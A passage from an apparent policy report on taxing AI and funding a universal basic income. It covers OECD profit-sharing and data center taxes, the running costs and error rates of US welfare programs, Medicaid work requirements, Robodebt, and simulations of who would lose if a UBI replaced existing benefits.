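The most developed plan for sharing technology profits between countries was part of a 2021 agreement brokered by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. It was not designed for AI. For the largest and most profitable multinationals, the plan would have divided the right to tax a quarter of any profit above 10 percent of revenue among countries, according to where the companies made their sales.

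Suppose an AI company had €40 billion in sales and €10 billion in profit. Under the OECD plan, the first €4 billion of profit would be exempt, and countries would share the right to tax a quarter of the other €6 billion, or €1.5 billion. A country with 2 percent of the sales could tax €30 million and would collect €7.5 million at a 25 percent rate. A 3 percent digital services tax on sales in that country would raise €24 million. A company that made a loss would owe nothing under the OECD plan. The Philippines would still get nothing for the Manila layoffs, because the sale took place in the United States.

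An EU official quoted by 冯 said that agreement was effectively dead. The proposed EU tax would share revenue on a smaller scale by funding a common budget that also supports members without large AI companies. To help workers in Manila, the countries that collect AI taxes would have to send some of the money abroad or divide it according to lost jobs, which are much harder to measure than sales.

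### Would AI development move abroad?

Critics say a national AI tax would help foreign competitors. Palmer Luckey, founder of the defense company Anduril, argues that a US token tax would mostly make foreign models more attractive, according to Wossnig. This is a strong objection to a tax on American AI companies' worldwide revenue, because Anthropic would owe the tax on all its sales while a Chinese competitor would owe nothing.

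The objection that companies would move work abroad is much weaker against a tax on sales. If Britain taxed AI sales to British customers, a company would owe the same amount whether its researchers worked in London or San Francisco, so the tax would give it no reason to move them. The company might, however, raise its British prices or offer fewer services in Britain. The United States could likewise tax sales to American customers by domestic and foreign companies.

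Studies of other industries cited by Wossnig give a rough idea of how companies might respond. They suggest that a 10 percent rise in the cost of using capital reduces investment by about 5 to 10 percent, and that each percentage point of difference between two countries' tax rates changes the profit a company reports by about 0.8 percent. If the rates were 25 and 15 percent, the higher-tax country would lose about 8 percent of reported profit.

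These figures suggest that a small data center tax would have little effect on investment. Under the electricity tax proposed in Congress, a 100-megawatt data center would owe almost $9 million a year. If its chips, buildings, financing and power cost $1 billion a year, the tax would add about 0.9 percent to that cost and reduce investment by 0.4 to 0.9 percent. A tax that added 20 percent to costs would reduce investment by 10 to 20 percent.

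The response to an AI tax could be larger than the averages from other industries. After South Korea made a small cut to its tax credit for automation, its robot installations fell well behind Japan's, and those companies were deciding how much equipment to buy, not which country to put it in. A company choosing between two equally good sites for a data center could respond to an even smaller difference in tax, a choice those averages do not measure.

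Wossnig also tested what happens if the AI's owner offers less AI as taxes rise. Output fell to about 78 percent of its untaxed level, and revenue was 5 to 25 percent lower than without this response. Revenue still kept increasing as the tax rate rose to 40 percent. But Wossnig capped the yearly damage to keep the results plausible, so the results don't rule out a rate at which revenue would start to fall.

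Unlike countries that import AI, a country that is home to AI companies can tax their owners directly. When the simulation assumes domestic owners, the license fees stay in the country but make wealth more unequal. A 5 percent annual wealth tax brings inequality back to about the level with foreign owners. But research on wealth taxes suggests that each percentage point of tax reduces the number of very wealthy residents by about 2 percent, so a 5 percent tax might drive away about a tenth of them.

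## How much would scrapping welfare administration save?

Scrapping welfare administration would cover little of the cost of a universal basic income (UBI). Some supporters hope it would provide part of the money because taxes on AI can't yet pay for a UBI. The main US cash and food programs cost about $28 billion a year to run, or roughly $80 per resident, which would pay for two days of a UBI of $15,000 a year. A UBI would also cost money to run. Welfare programs make many mistakes and miss many people who qualify, but fixing those problems would often raise spending.

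### What the programs cost to run

The Social Security Administration (SSA) spends about ten times as much per person to run its means-tested program, Supplemental Security Income (SSI), as it does to run its pension system. Administering pensions for 62.3 million retirees and survivors cost $4.3 billion in 2025, or about $69 per person, according to SSA's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report*. SSI cost $5.0 billion to run for 7.3 million people, or about $685 per person, according to SSA's *2026 Annual Report of the SSI Program*.

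The agency calculates a pension from a worker's earnings record and then mostly just raises it with prices, but it has to work out an SSI payment every month from the recipient's income, savings and living arrangements. Most SSI recipients must also pass a medical test, which accounts for part of the difference. Disability insurance has a medical test but no limit on savings, and it costs about $330 per person to run.

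States run SNAP, the food assistance program, and share its administrative costs with the federal government. The Department of Agriculture planned to contribute $6.02 billion in fiscal 2025 for certifying applicants, computer systems, quality control and fraud control. States pay a similar amount, for a total of about $12 billion.

The table also gives improper payment rates for fiscal 2025 from *Improper Payments*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. The running costs for cash assistance (TANF), the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) and Medicaid are rough figures based on federal spending reports and Internal Revenue Service (IRS) estimates.

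| Program | Running cost per year | Share of program spending | Improper payment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security pensions | $4.3 billion | 0.3% | Not listed |
| Disability insurance | $2.7 billion | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| SSI | $5.0 billion | 7% | 11.6% |
| SNAP | About $12 billion | About 11% | 10.9% |
| TANF | About $3 billion | About 10% | No estimate |
| EITC | About $0.6 billion | About 1% | 32.7% |
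| Medicaid | About $40 billion | About 4% | 6.1% |

Without Medicaid, the running costs add up to about $28 billion, so replacing all six programs with a UBI could save at most about $80 a year per resident. A plan that kept Social Security pensions and disability insurance could save at most $21 billion, or $60 per resident. Ending Medicaid's administration would save about another $117 per resident, but only if the government stopped providing health coverage to people on low incomes.

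Much of the saving would go to the states, while the federal government would presumably pay for the UBI. Under a 2025 law, the federal share of SNAP's state administrative costs falls from 50 percent to 25 percent in fiscal 2027, according to USDA's *Proposed Rule* (2026). States would then pay about $9 billion of the $12 billion, and they would keep that money if SNAP ended. The federal government also could not close the SSA, because the agency helps run Medicare and verifies data for other programs, according to the Congressional Research Service.

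Britain tried to save money by merging six means-tested benefits into one monthly payment, Universal Credit. In 2018 the National Audit Office found that the new benefit cost £699 per claim to run, against a target of £173 by 2024–25. With an average award of roughly £10,000 a year, the 2018 cost would be about 7 percent of spending and the target less than 2 percent. Merging benefits can reduce the number of offices, but Universal Credit still depends on income, and the calculations this requires cause errors. The government estimated that overpayments made up 9.7 percent of Universal Credit spending in 2024–25.

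### Would a UBI recover improper payments?

Improper payments are larger than running costs. GAO estimates that they totaled $186 billion across the federal government in fiscal 2025, and that 82 percent of that was overpayments. Improper payments in the EITC, SNAP, SSI and disability insurance together came to about $41 billion, or $120 per resident.

Adding that $120 to the savings from ending the programs would count the same money twice. Closing SNAP, for example, would free its whole benefit budget of about $95 billion, which already includes the roughly $10 billion in errors.

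In many cases, a UBI would make an improper payment legitimate without saving any money. Suppose a disabled woman receives the maximum SSI payment of $994 a month and has $3,000 in the bank. The savings limit for a single person is $2,000, so the whole payment is improper. If a UBI with no savings limit paid her $994 a month instead, the payment would be proper, but the government would spend the same amount. A UBI would also pay people who were correctly refused SSI.

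A program that is cheap to run can have a high rate of improper payments. The IRS pays the EITC through tax returns, without a separate application or interview, which keeps the running cost at about 1 percent of spending. But the size of the credit depends on facts such as where a child lived for most of the year, which the IRS can't easily check from a tax return. The EITC's improper payment rate is 32.7 percent, the highest of any program in the table. Disability insurance costs more to run relative to its spending, but its improper payment rate is only 1.6 percent.

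Cutting staff could cost more than it saves if a program keeps its complicated rules. SSA reports that its reviews of SSI recipients' finances and living arrangements save billions of dollars for a comparatively small administrative cost. It expects to complete at least 2.6 million of them in fiscal 2026.

Improper payments are often honest mistakes. USDA (2026) reported a SNAP error rate of 10.62 percent for fiscal 2025 and called it evidence of significant waste by states. But the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a think tank that supports the program, attributes the errors largely to unintentional mistakes, often by the program's own administrators. The rate also counts both overpayments and underpayments. Overpayments were 9.28 percent of benefits, according to CBPP (2026), which leaves underpayments of about 1.3 percent, or $1.3 billion that households were owed.

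From October 2027, most states with high SNAP error rates will have to pay 5 to 15 percent of benefit costs. CBPP expects the total bill to be roughly $9 billion. States will have a strong reason to ask for more documents, which could reduce overpayments but leave more eligible families without help.

The figures also leave out some programs. GAO has no estimate for TANF because the Department of Health and Human Services lacks the authority to require the necessary data from states.

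### Claimants' time and unclaimed benefits

Government budgets do not include the hours people spend applying for help. In a 1999 study for USDA, Michael Ponza and colleagues found that applying for food stamps, as SNAP was then called, took nearly five hours on average. Online forms have changed the process since then, so the figure is only a rough guide. If 20 million households each spent five hours a year on applications and renewals, and their time was worth $15 an hour, the total would be $1.5 billion, an eighth of what governments spend to administer SNAP.

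Putting a price on those hours leaves out the stress of waiting for a decision or losing benefits over a missing document. A UBI would remove most of this burden, since people would not have to report their income and savings to a benefit office. This is an advantage, but it would not help pay for the UBI.

Automatic payments would reduce poverty by reaching people who don't claim the benefits they are entitled to, but they would also increase spending. The IRS estimates that about one in five people eligible for the EITC do not receive it. If they all claimed it, and their credits were half the average size, the program would cost about $8 billion more a year, which is more than ten times its administrative cost.

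SNAP recently changed in the opposite direction when the 2025 law extended its work requirement to more people, including those aged 55 to 64 and parents of children aged 14 to 17. Participation fell by 14 percent, from 41.7 million people in June 2025 to 35.9 million in August 2026, according to ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026). In Arizona it fell by about half, which state officials blamed on their difficulty putting the new rules into practice.

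At about $2,300 a year per person, 5.8 million fewer recipients would reduce benefit spending by about $13 billion a year, slightly more than the cost of running SNAP. Some of these people no longer qualified and others may have found work, so it is unclear how many went without benefits because of paperwork. Still, a government can save more by reducing participation than by closing every SNAP office. A UBI would instead pay everyone, including people who never applied for SNAP.

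### Georgia's work requirement

Work requirements are a good test of how much extra conditions cost to administer. Georgia began offering Medicaid to more low-income adults in July 2023, provided they spent enough time working, studying or volunteering. Its program, Pathways to Coverage, required them to prove this when they applied and again every month.

By March 2025, Georgia had spent $80.3 million on the program, including $54.2 million on administration, or about $2 for every $1 spent on health care, according to GAO's *Medicaid Demonstrations* (2025). The federal government covered 88 percent of the administrative cost. GAO found that federal officials had not asked for an estimate of that cost before approving the program. They had also covered 90 percent of the cost of a media strategy and branding, a rate meant for computer systems.

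Georgia had projected 25,000 enrollees in the first year, but only about 7,500 people had coverage in May 2025, according to Capitol Beat (2025). By then, administrative spending had exceeded $7,000 per person enrolled. By the end of August, 9,175 of the nearly 250,000 people eligible had signed up, or less than 4 percent. ProPublica, which had investigated the program with the news outlet The Current, blamed the low enrollment on faults in the online system, understaffing and red tape.

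The Georgia Budget and Policy Institute's *Pathways to Coverage* found that the work requirement stopped about 54 percent of interested people from applying. Paperwork problems, such as a missing document, accounted for about 22 percent of refused applications and 30 percent of removals from the program.

These costs are not typical of a mature program, because Georgia had to build new computer systems before it could enroll anyone, and a lawsuit delayed the launch by two years. Administration fell from 96.5 percent of spending in fiscal 2023 to 58.8 percent in 2024, according to the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2025). *Georgia Helped Inspire the Medicaid Work Rules* (Lumpkins and Whitehead, 2026) reported in November that enrollment had since risen above 20,000. That is still well short of the 64,000 that federal and state officials had estimated, according to Georgetown CCF's *Tracking Georgia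 Implementation of H.R. 1 Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements*. Georgia officials told ProPublica that they had never designed the program to maximize enrollment.

Pathways expires at the end of 2026 unless Georgia renews it, and Governor-elect Keisha Lance Bottoms wants to extend Medicaid to most low-income adults instead. That would cut the number of uninsured low-income people nearly in half and cost the state less than keeping Pathways, according to *Medicaid expansion could cover nearly half of Georgia’s uninsured poor* (Hallerman, 2026).

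Most of this difference probably comes from federal funding rules, not from simpler administration. The federal government pays 90 percent of the cost of care under full expansion and 67 percent at Georgia's regular rate, according to Georgia Health Initiative's *Revisiting Medicaid Expansion in Georgia* (2026). For $100 million of care, Georgia would pay $10 million under expansion and $33 million at the regular rate. The state could therefore buy more than three times as much care for the same money, even if it saved nothing on paperwork.

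### The new federal work rules

The 2025 law extends work requirements to Medicaid in most of the country from January 2027. Unless they are exempt, adults covered through Medicaid expansion must each month earn at least $580 or report 80 hours of work or similar activity. States will check when people apply and every six months afterward, according to Georgetown CCF's *Tracking Implementation of H.R. 1 Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements* (2026). Nearly 20 million people had expansion coverage in 2025.

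Supporters expect the Medicaid work rules to move people out of poverty and save the federal government $325 billion over ten years, according to Michigan Public (2026). That averages $32.5 billion a year, more than it costs to run all the cash and food programs in the table. Most of the saving would come from covering fewer people. The Urban Institute, a think tank, estimates that between 4.9 million and 10.1 million people will lose Medicaid by 2028 because of the work rules and more frequent renewals. The Congressional Budget Office expects the work rules to leave 5.3 million more people uninsured by 2034, according to Fortune's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026). The two estimates aren't directly comparable because some people who lose Medicaid will find other insurance.

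Nebraska started early, applying the rules to new applicants in May 2026 and to existing recipients in July. At least 1,090 people lost coverage or had their applications refused in the first few months, according to Georgetown CCF's *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026). Of those who lost coverage at renewal, 92 percent had not supplied information the state requested. The figures do not show how many of them were working or should have been exempt. Joan Alker, who wrote the analysis and opposes the rules, noted that another 4,434 applicants could not enroll for an unspecified "other reason," so the number turned away because of the new rules may be higher.

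States may now wait until July 2027 to remove people who do not comply with Medicaid work requirements. Landi (2026), in *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months*, described the delay as time to test and improve the systems. During those six months, states must still check whether people meet the requirements, so a state that waits will pay for the checks before it saves anything on benefits.

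The Georgia and Nebraska cases support the claim that adding conditions can be expensive and can exclude people because of paperwork, but they don't show that removing conditions would save money overall. If a state spends $20 million on checks and avoids $100 million in care costs as a result, ending the checks will cost it a net $80 million. Whether that is worth doing depends on how many of the people affected should have had coverage.

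### What a UBI would still need

*A Disarmingly Simple Idea?* (2012), by the political theorist Jurgen De Wispelaere and the legal scholar Lindsay Stirton, identifies three practical difficulties with basic income that supporters often overlook. The government needs a complete, current register of everyone entitled to the payment and a way to get money to all of them. It also needs to find and correct mistakes, even though supporters want to end the monitoring of claimants.

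The United States has no population register, so when Congress approved pandemic payments of up to $1,200 per adult in March 2020, the IRS relied on tax returns and Social Security records. Within about three weeks, it began paying people whose details it already had. But in September it wrote to about 9 million people who did not normally file tax returns and might have missed the payment. Many had very low incomes, so the records were least complete for the people who most needed the money.

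By the end of April 2020, the government had also sent nearly $1.4 billion of these payments to about 1.1 million dead people, according to GAO. SSA has since shared its death records with the Treasury's payment-checking system under a pilot program, and a new law makes that sharing permanent from December 27, 2026. Administrators of a monthly UBI would need to promptly record deaths, births, changes of address, and moves into or out of the country.

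Officials would also have to decide who counts as a resident, and check citizenship if only citizens qualified. If children received a payment, officials would need to know which parent should get it when the parents live apart. People would need a way to appeal if the government refused to pay them or sent their money to someone else.

People without bank accounts are harder to pay. About 5.6 million US households had none in 2023, according to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. In 2020 the government mailed prepaid debit cards to nearly 4 million people, and some threw them away because they looked like junk mail. A UBI could use cards, post offices or free public accounts, but each would need staff to handle problems such as lost cards and stolen identities.

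Administering Social Security pensions costs $69 per person, which gives a rough upper estimate for a UBI. At that rate, administering payments to 342 million residents would cost about $24 billion a year, nearly all of the $28 billion saved by closing the other programs. A UBI should cost much less per person to administer, because nobody would have to calculate lifetime earnings and parents could receive their children's payments with their own. If it cost a third as much, or about $8 billion, the net saving would be around $20 billion a year, or $58 per resident.

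That figure also assumes the UBI replaces every program completely. If disabled people needed more than the standard payment, officials would still have to decide who was disabled. Many current recipients would need extra help to avoid losing money, and each supplement would bring back some eligibility checks.

The government would also have to collect the taxes that fund the payment. The IRS spends roughly 35 cents to collect each $100. At that average rate, raising $5.1 trillion would cost about $18 billion. Raising the rate of an existing tax would cost far less because the forms, staff and computers are already in place. A token tax that required auditors to inspect AI models could cost more per dollar raised. If income tax paid for the UBI, the government would still need to know what people earned, but it would use that information to set their tax bills instead of their benefits.

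### Could simpler rules or software achieve the same?

Governments could reduce administrative costs without a UBI. If simpler rules and better software halved the cost of running SNAP and SSI, governments would save about $8.5 billion a year, or $25 per resident. That is more than 40 percent of the net saving from the UBI in the example, and it would not require raising $5 trillion.

Changing a rule can prevent errors more reliably than enforcing it more carefully. SSA says that by far the most common reason for improper SSI payments is savings above the limit, which has been $2,000 for a single person since 1989. If Congress raised or abolished the limit, officials would have fewer bank accounts to check, and recipients could keep money for a car repair without losing their income. But more people would qualify, so spending on benefits would rise.

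SSA has instead automated more of the checks. In April 2025 it began receiving wage data from a payroll company, which saves staff from entering wages by hand. Recipients also have less to report, which makes it easier to stay on SSI. Since April 2026 SSA has also electronically checked bank balances for all newly approved SSI claims from blind and disabled people, no matter how little money they report having. This may make it harder to qualify.

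Nebraska's Medicaid agency similarly uses existing data to confirm, without paperwork, that about three-quarters of people subject to the work rules comply with them, according to Michigan Public. Georgetown CCF found that 97 percent of those who renewed by meeting the activity requirement did so because they earned enough. Automatic checks work well for employees with regular wages but are less useful for people who are paid in cash, care for a relative or volunteer, since those activities may not appear in any database.

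Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how automation can go wrong. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared people's annual income reported to the tax office with the income they had declared to the benefits agency every two weeks. When the figures differed, software often assumed that people's earnings had been spread evenly across the year.

Suppose a man had no work for the first half of the year, claimed unemployment benefits, and then earned A$26,000 in the second half. The software would spread his income evenly over the year's 26 two-week periods and count him as having earned A$1,000 in each, including those when he had earned nothing. He would then receive a demand to repay benefits he had been entitled to, and would have to find old payslips to prove it was wrong.

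The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from more than 400,000 people. It later repaid what it had collected and settled a class action. A royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" in 2023 and found it had cost over A$500 million more than it saved. The calculation was fast and cheap, but it relied on a false assumption, and the government had removed much of the human checking that might have caught it.

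The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The software it used to select claims for investigation treated foreign nationality as a sign of higher risk. But much of the damage came from harsh rules and the officials who applied them. A parent who had missed a small contribution or a signature could have to repay a whole year of benefits, often tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

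Agencies could reduce this danger by letting software approve claims but requiring a person to review any decision to refuse, cut or recover a benefit. They would save less on staff, and some overpayments would get through, as they do with the EITC. More capable AI could help by reading documents and telling claimants what is missing, but it could also apply a bad rule to millions of people before anyone noticed.

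A flat UBI would avoid the mistake behind Robodebt because the payment would not depend on what someone earned in a given two weeks. The same man would still owe tax on his A$26,000, and the tax office could still get his bill wrong, but it would not have to guess when he earned the money because the tax would be on his annual income.

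## Who would lose if a universal income replaced existing benefits?

Anyone whose current benefits are worth more than the UBI would lose money. In the United States, that includes many disabled people, retirees and single parents on low incomes. Most of the gains would go to working-age adults without children or disabilities, who now receive very little in benefits. A larger UBI would leave fewer people worse off, but it would cost far more than the programs it replaced.

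### Dividing the same budget equally

Suppose a government spends $30,000 a year on benefits for ten adults. One gets $15,000, two get $6,000 each, one gets $3,000 and six get nothing. If it split the money equally, each would get $3,000. The person with the largest benefit would lose $12,000, the two with $6,000 would lose $3,000 each, and the six with nothing would gain $3,000 each. To make sure nobody lost, the government would have to pay everyone $15,000, which would cost five times what it spends now.

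The OECD's *Basic income as a policy option* (2017) describes the same problem in real benefit systems. If governments spread their working-age cash benefits equally among everyone below retirement age, the payment would be far below the poverty line.

Hoynes and Rothstein (2019), in *Universal Basic Income in the US and Advanced Countries*, estimated that if the United States kept Social Security pensions, Medicare and Medicaid, ending its other main benefit programs would cover only about a fifth of the cost of paying every adult $12,000 a year, or about $2,400 each. Their figures also do not support Charles Murray's view that replacing everything would roughly pay for itself. His plan pays less and ends many more programs, including student loans and farm price supports.

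Hoynes and Rothstein used a 2017 household survey to find out who receives existing benefits. They counted cash, food aid and tax credits but not health coverage, and adjusted for household size. Households with an older member received an average of $12,600 per person a year, those with a disabled member $8,000, those with children $2,200, and all others $500. People tend to underreport benefits in surveys, so the true amounts are probably higher.

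Many people in households with no children, older people or disabled members are poor. The typical household of this kind received less than $250 per person in benefits, even if nobody in it had earnings. An unemployed single adult with no benefits would therefore gain if a payment of just $2,400 replaced existing programs, while a disabled adult could lose thousands of dollars.

Retirees would lose heavily if the UBI also replaced Social Security and Medicare. Hoynes and Rothstein estimate that the average older person's benefits would fall by more than a third, even if insurers sold them health coverage at cost.

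### The OECD's four-country simulation

Browne and Immervoll (2018), in *Mechanics of replacing benefit systems with a basic income*, give the full account of simulations that the OECD first published in 2017. They applied the 2015 tax and benefit rules of Finland, France, Italy and the United Kingdom to data on real households. They then simulated replacing most benefits for people below retirement age, including unemployment benefits, family benefits and early retirement pensions, with a basic income. To help pay for it, they taxed the basic income and abolished the tax-free allowance, the part of a person's income that is not taxed. They set each country's payment so that the whole change cost the government nothing.

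| Country | Monthly payment per adult, after tax | Share of poverty line for one person | Extra tax revenue, share of GDP | People who fall into poverty | People who leave poverty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | €527 | 49% | 10.2% | 3% | 2% |
| France | €456 | 50% | 5.6% | 5% | 2% |
| Italy | €158 | 21% | 2.0% | 4% | 4% |
| United Kingdom | £230 | 33% | 6.1% | 7% | 2% |

Poverty rose from about 10 to 15 percent in the United Kingdom and from 6 to 9 percent in France. It rose slightly in Finland and hardly changed in Italy. Yet income inequality fell a little in every country except Finland, so a basic income can make incomes more equal overall while pushing more people below the poverty line.

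The simulation probably understates how much full replacement would hurt the people with the greatest needs. To avoid building hardship into the plan, Browne and Immervoll let disabled people keep any existing benefits above the basic income amount and let tenants keep their housing benefits. They also left pensions unchanged for people above retirement age, and assumed that nobody would work more or less.

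Introducing the changes one at a time helped explain the results. Cutting every benefit to the level of the country's minimum income benefit caused losses at all income levels. Extending that minimum to people who had been getting nothing produced large gains. Paying it to individuals instead of families then helped couples, because most existing systems pay a couple less than twice the single rate, but hurt single parents, who often receive extra support. Finally, the tax changes took money from nearly everyone.

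Who lost depended on each country's present system. In France and Italy, many of the losers were early retirees and unemployed people whose insurance benefits had reflected their former wages. Kela, Finland's benefits agency, notes in *The OECD and the problems of basic income* that early retirees and low-income single parents in Finland would lose, while people on middle incomes would generally gain. Britain had few generous benefits to cut, so abolishing them freed little money, and the payment had to be 28 percent below the existing minimum. Even so, some of the poorest British households gained because they had not been claiming the benefits they were entitled to.

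### Simulations with larger payments

A more generous UBI can avoid many of these losses. *The Cost of Basic Income in the United Kingdom* (Widerquist and Arndt, 2023) simulated payments of £8,040 a year for adults and £4,020 for children. The adult payment is nearly three times the OECD's British figure of £2,760. The paper estimated that the scheme would have a net annual cost of £45 billion, or 2 percent of GDP, and that about 54 percent of families would gain. But people who gained overall would face a 50 percent tax on each extra pound of income, so a single adult earning £16,080 would pay back the full £8,040 in tax.

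BIEN's *New study proves the feasibility of a European Basic Income* (2024) reports on an EU-wide study that concluded a basic income could eliminate poverty and was economically viable. This is compatible with the OECD result, because the OECD tested what governments could pay if they abolished benefits and tax-free allowances but left tax rates unchanged. A payment that ends poverty needs much more money.

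Some people could also lose from the higher taxes needed to fund a UBI. *Universal basic income in a financial equilibrium* (2026) describes an economic model in which a UBI helps adults who lose their jobs but leaves later generations worse off. The taxes reduce education, skills and investment, and these losses outweigh the benefits of the safety net. Such results depend on how strongly people respond to taxes, and Dynan and colleagues note that recent models reach a range of conclusions.

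### A disabled adult and a low-paid worker

A woman who lives alone, cannot work because of a disability and has no other income would get less from a UBI of $12,000 a year than from SSI alone. The maximum federal SSI payment will be $1,029 a month from January 2027, or $12,348 a year, according to the Social Security Administration's *SSI amounts for 2027*.

She can also get food assistance from SNAP. USDA's *SNAP* (2026) sets the maximum for one person at $306 a month and the standard deduction at $217. If her rent and utilities cost $800 a month, her benefit works out as follows:

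1. Her income after the standard deduction is $1,029 − $217 = $812.
2. She can also deduct housing costs above half of that amount, which is $800 − $406 = $394.
3. This leaves $418 of countable income. SNAP expects her to spend 30 percent of it on food, or $126 after rounding up.
4. Her benefit is $306 − $126 = $180 a month.

A person who receives $1,209 a month from SSI and SNAP combined gets $14,508 a year. If a UBI of $12,000 a year replaced both programs, that person would lose $2,508 a year, and their income would fall from 91 percent of the federal poverty line to 75 percent.

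The loss is much larger for someone who also receives housing aid. Tenants with federal rental assistance generally pay about 30 percent of their income toward rent and utilities. With this aid, the woman in this example would pay $309, and the program would cover the other $491. Her SNAP benefit would fall to $62 because she would no longer have high housing costs to deduct. She would have $782 a month left after paying for housing, compared with $200 if the UBI replaced all three programs.

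In most states, people who receive SSI also get health coverage through Medicaid. If the UBI replaced Medicaid too, she would have to pay for insurance, medicines and any help she needs at home out of the same $200.

A single worker with no children who earns $24,000 a year, or $2,000 a month, is above SNAP's standard monthly income limit of $1,729. Some states use a higher limit, but with the same housing costs the worker would get only the minimum benefit of $25 a month. If a 25 percent tax on earnings paid for the UBI, the worker would receive $12,000, pay $6,000 in extra tax and end up about $6,000 ahead. If a tax on AI paid for it, the gain could be the full $12,000. Either way, the change would help someone above the poverty line and make someone below it poorer.

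Not every SSI recipient would lose, because most receive less than the maximum. According to the Roosevelt Institute's *Estimating the Cost and Impacts of the SSI Restoration Act*, SSI falls by a dollar for each dollar of Social Security or other unearned income after the first $20. Someone with a $700 Social Security benefit would get $349 from SSI in 2027 and have $1,049 a month in total. If the UBI replaced SSI but not Social Security, that person would have $1,700.

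### Why equal cash is a poor substitute for some programs

Equal payments don't give everyone the same standard of living. Someone who uses a wheelchair may need a more expensive apartment and paid help to get dressed. Rents vary widely between cities, so $1,000 a month might cover housing in one place and not in another. Kenworthy points out in *Universal basic income* that programs can respond to such differences. As a country gets richer, policymakers may therefore prefer to spend extra money on those programs instead of raising the UBI.

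Insurance is even harder to replace because its purpose is to pay unequal amounts. Suppose 100 people each face a 10 percent chance of an illness that costs $50,000 to treat. A public health program would spend about $500,000 on the ten who fall ill. The same budget split equally would give each person $5,000, leaving each of the ten sick people $45,000 short and the other 90 with money they do not need for treatment. People could use the $5,000 to buy private insurance, but insurers would charge people who were already ill far more unless the law stopped them.

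Replacing unemployment insurance with a UBI would hurt people who are between jobs for a few months. A call center agent who earned $40,000 a year would typically receive about $1,667 a month from the insurance after a layoff, compared with $1,000 from the UBI. But the insurance generally stops after 26 weeks, while the UBI would continue, so the change would help people who cannot find work for a year or have never had a job.

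Browne and Immervoll add that unemployment benefits help steady the economy in a recession because spending on them rises automatically when people lose their jobs, while spending on a UBI stays the same.

### The case for replacement

The strongest economic reason to replace means-tested benefits is that people lose them as they earn more. Once a person earns more than $85 a month, SSI falls by 50 cents for each extra dollar earned. SNAP benefits also shrink as earnings rise.

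Suppose the disabled woman without housing aid finds a part-time job that pays $500 a month. Her SSI falls by about $207 and her SNAP benefit by $87, so her income rises by about $205. With the UBI and a 25 percent tax on earnings, she would keep $375 of the $500. Once she earned more than about $600 a month, she would be better off with the UBI than with her present benefits. These figures leave out payroll tax, the small tax credit for low-paid workers without children, and any effect on her health coverage, which could matter more than the extra cash.

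Low-paid American parents would lose a reward for working if a UBI replaced the Earned Income Tax Credit. In 2017 the credit added 40 cents to each dollar that a low-paid parent of two earned, up to a maximum of more than $5,500 a year. Until 1996, by contrast, the main cash program for single mothers cut benefits by at least 66 cents for each extra dollar they earned, and for most of its history by the whole dollar. Hoynes and Rothstein cite research showing that, with all programs combined, work incentives are now positive at very low incomes and losses are modest as benefits phase out.

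In Europe, the OECD simulation found that a basic income would strengthen some people's incentive to work and weaken others'. It measured how much of a person's earnings they lose to higher taxes and lower benefits when they take a job. For the only earner in a Finnish couple with two children, at two-thirds of the average wage, this share would fall by 26 percentage points, so on pay of €2,000 a month they would keep €520 more than under the existing system. If the other partner then took a similar job, the share lost from those earnings would rise by 17 points, so they would keep €340 less on the same pay. Since many second earners are married women, the overall effect on employment could be negative. Trials of cash payments give some direct evidence on work, but none has tested a national program.

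A UBI would also reach people that existing benefits miss. In about half of OECD countries, fewer than half of active jobseekers receive unemployment benefits, according to Browne and Immervoll. Couples would gain some independence, because each partner would receive their own payment regardless of what the other earned.

Equal payments could also carry less stigma, because receiving one would not reveal a person's income or health. Only about half of the families entitled to the old cash program for single mothers claimed it, partly because of stigma. By contrast, parents in one study described the Earned Income Tax Credit as a work bonus. But that credit goes only to people who work, so the comparison does not show that making payments universal would be enough to remove stigma.

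These arguments are strongest for adults whom existing benefits don't reach. They are weaker for the disabled woman in the example, who already gets most of what she is entitled to and may have little prospect of earning $600 a month. Dynan and colleagues conclude that a UBI would require cutting current recipients' benefits, increasing spending by a very large amount, or both.

### Keeping some benefits alongside a UBI

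Governments could keep certain benefits, but the result would depend on whether those programs counted the UBI as income. The table shows what would happen each month to the disabled woman with $800 in housing costs and no housing aid:

| Design | SSI | SNAP | UBI | Total | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present system | $1,029 | $180 | $0 | $1,209 | None |
| UBI replaces SSI and SNAP | $0 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | −$209 |
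| UBI replaces SSI, SNAP stays | $0 | $193 | $1,000 | $1,193 | −$16 |
| Both stay and count the UBI | $49 | $171 | $1,000 | $1,220 | +$11 |
| Both stay and ignore the UBI | $1,029 | $180 | $1,000 | $2,209 | +$1,000 |

If Congress added a UBI without changing the rules of SSI and SNAP, she would gain $11 a month, while most people would gain $1,000. She would still have to report her income and savings to keep $49 of SSI and $171 of SNAP. If both programs ignored the UBI, she would gain as much as everyone else, but the government would save nothing on benefits or their administration.

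A cheaper solution would replace SSI and SNAP but pay disabled people a supplement. The SSI recipient in this example would need $209 a month to avoid a loss. Paying that amount to all 7.3 million SSI recipients would cost about $18 billion a year, less than 1 percent of the cost of paying every adult $12,000. The Social Security Administration could stop checking recipients' savings and living arrangements, but it would still have to decide who was disabled. A flat supplement would also leave people with higher rents worse off than they are now.

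Housing aid would require its own checks on rents and incomes. With a $1,000 UBI and rental assistance, the woman would pay $300 toward her housing and have $700 left. That is $82 less than she has now but $500 more than if the UBI replaced her housing aid as well.

### Negative income taxes and other partial designs

A negative income tax would cost the government less upfront than a UBI, but it would not account for people's different needs. With no earnings, the disabled woman would receive the same $12,000 as under a UBI. Officials could stop asking about savings and disability, but they would need to know everyone's income. If they used annual tax returns, someone who lost a job in February might wait until the next year for help. Monthly payments that responded to a job loss would need monthly income records, which cause many of the errors in Universal Credit.

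Phasing out the payment also weakens the reward for work higher up the income scale. Hoynes and Rothstein considered a $12,000 payment that phased out between the median family income and the 75th percentile. In that range, single-adult families would lose an average of 27 cents of each extra dollar they earned, and married couples would lose 55 cents, on top of their existing taxes.

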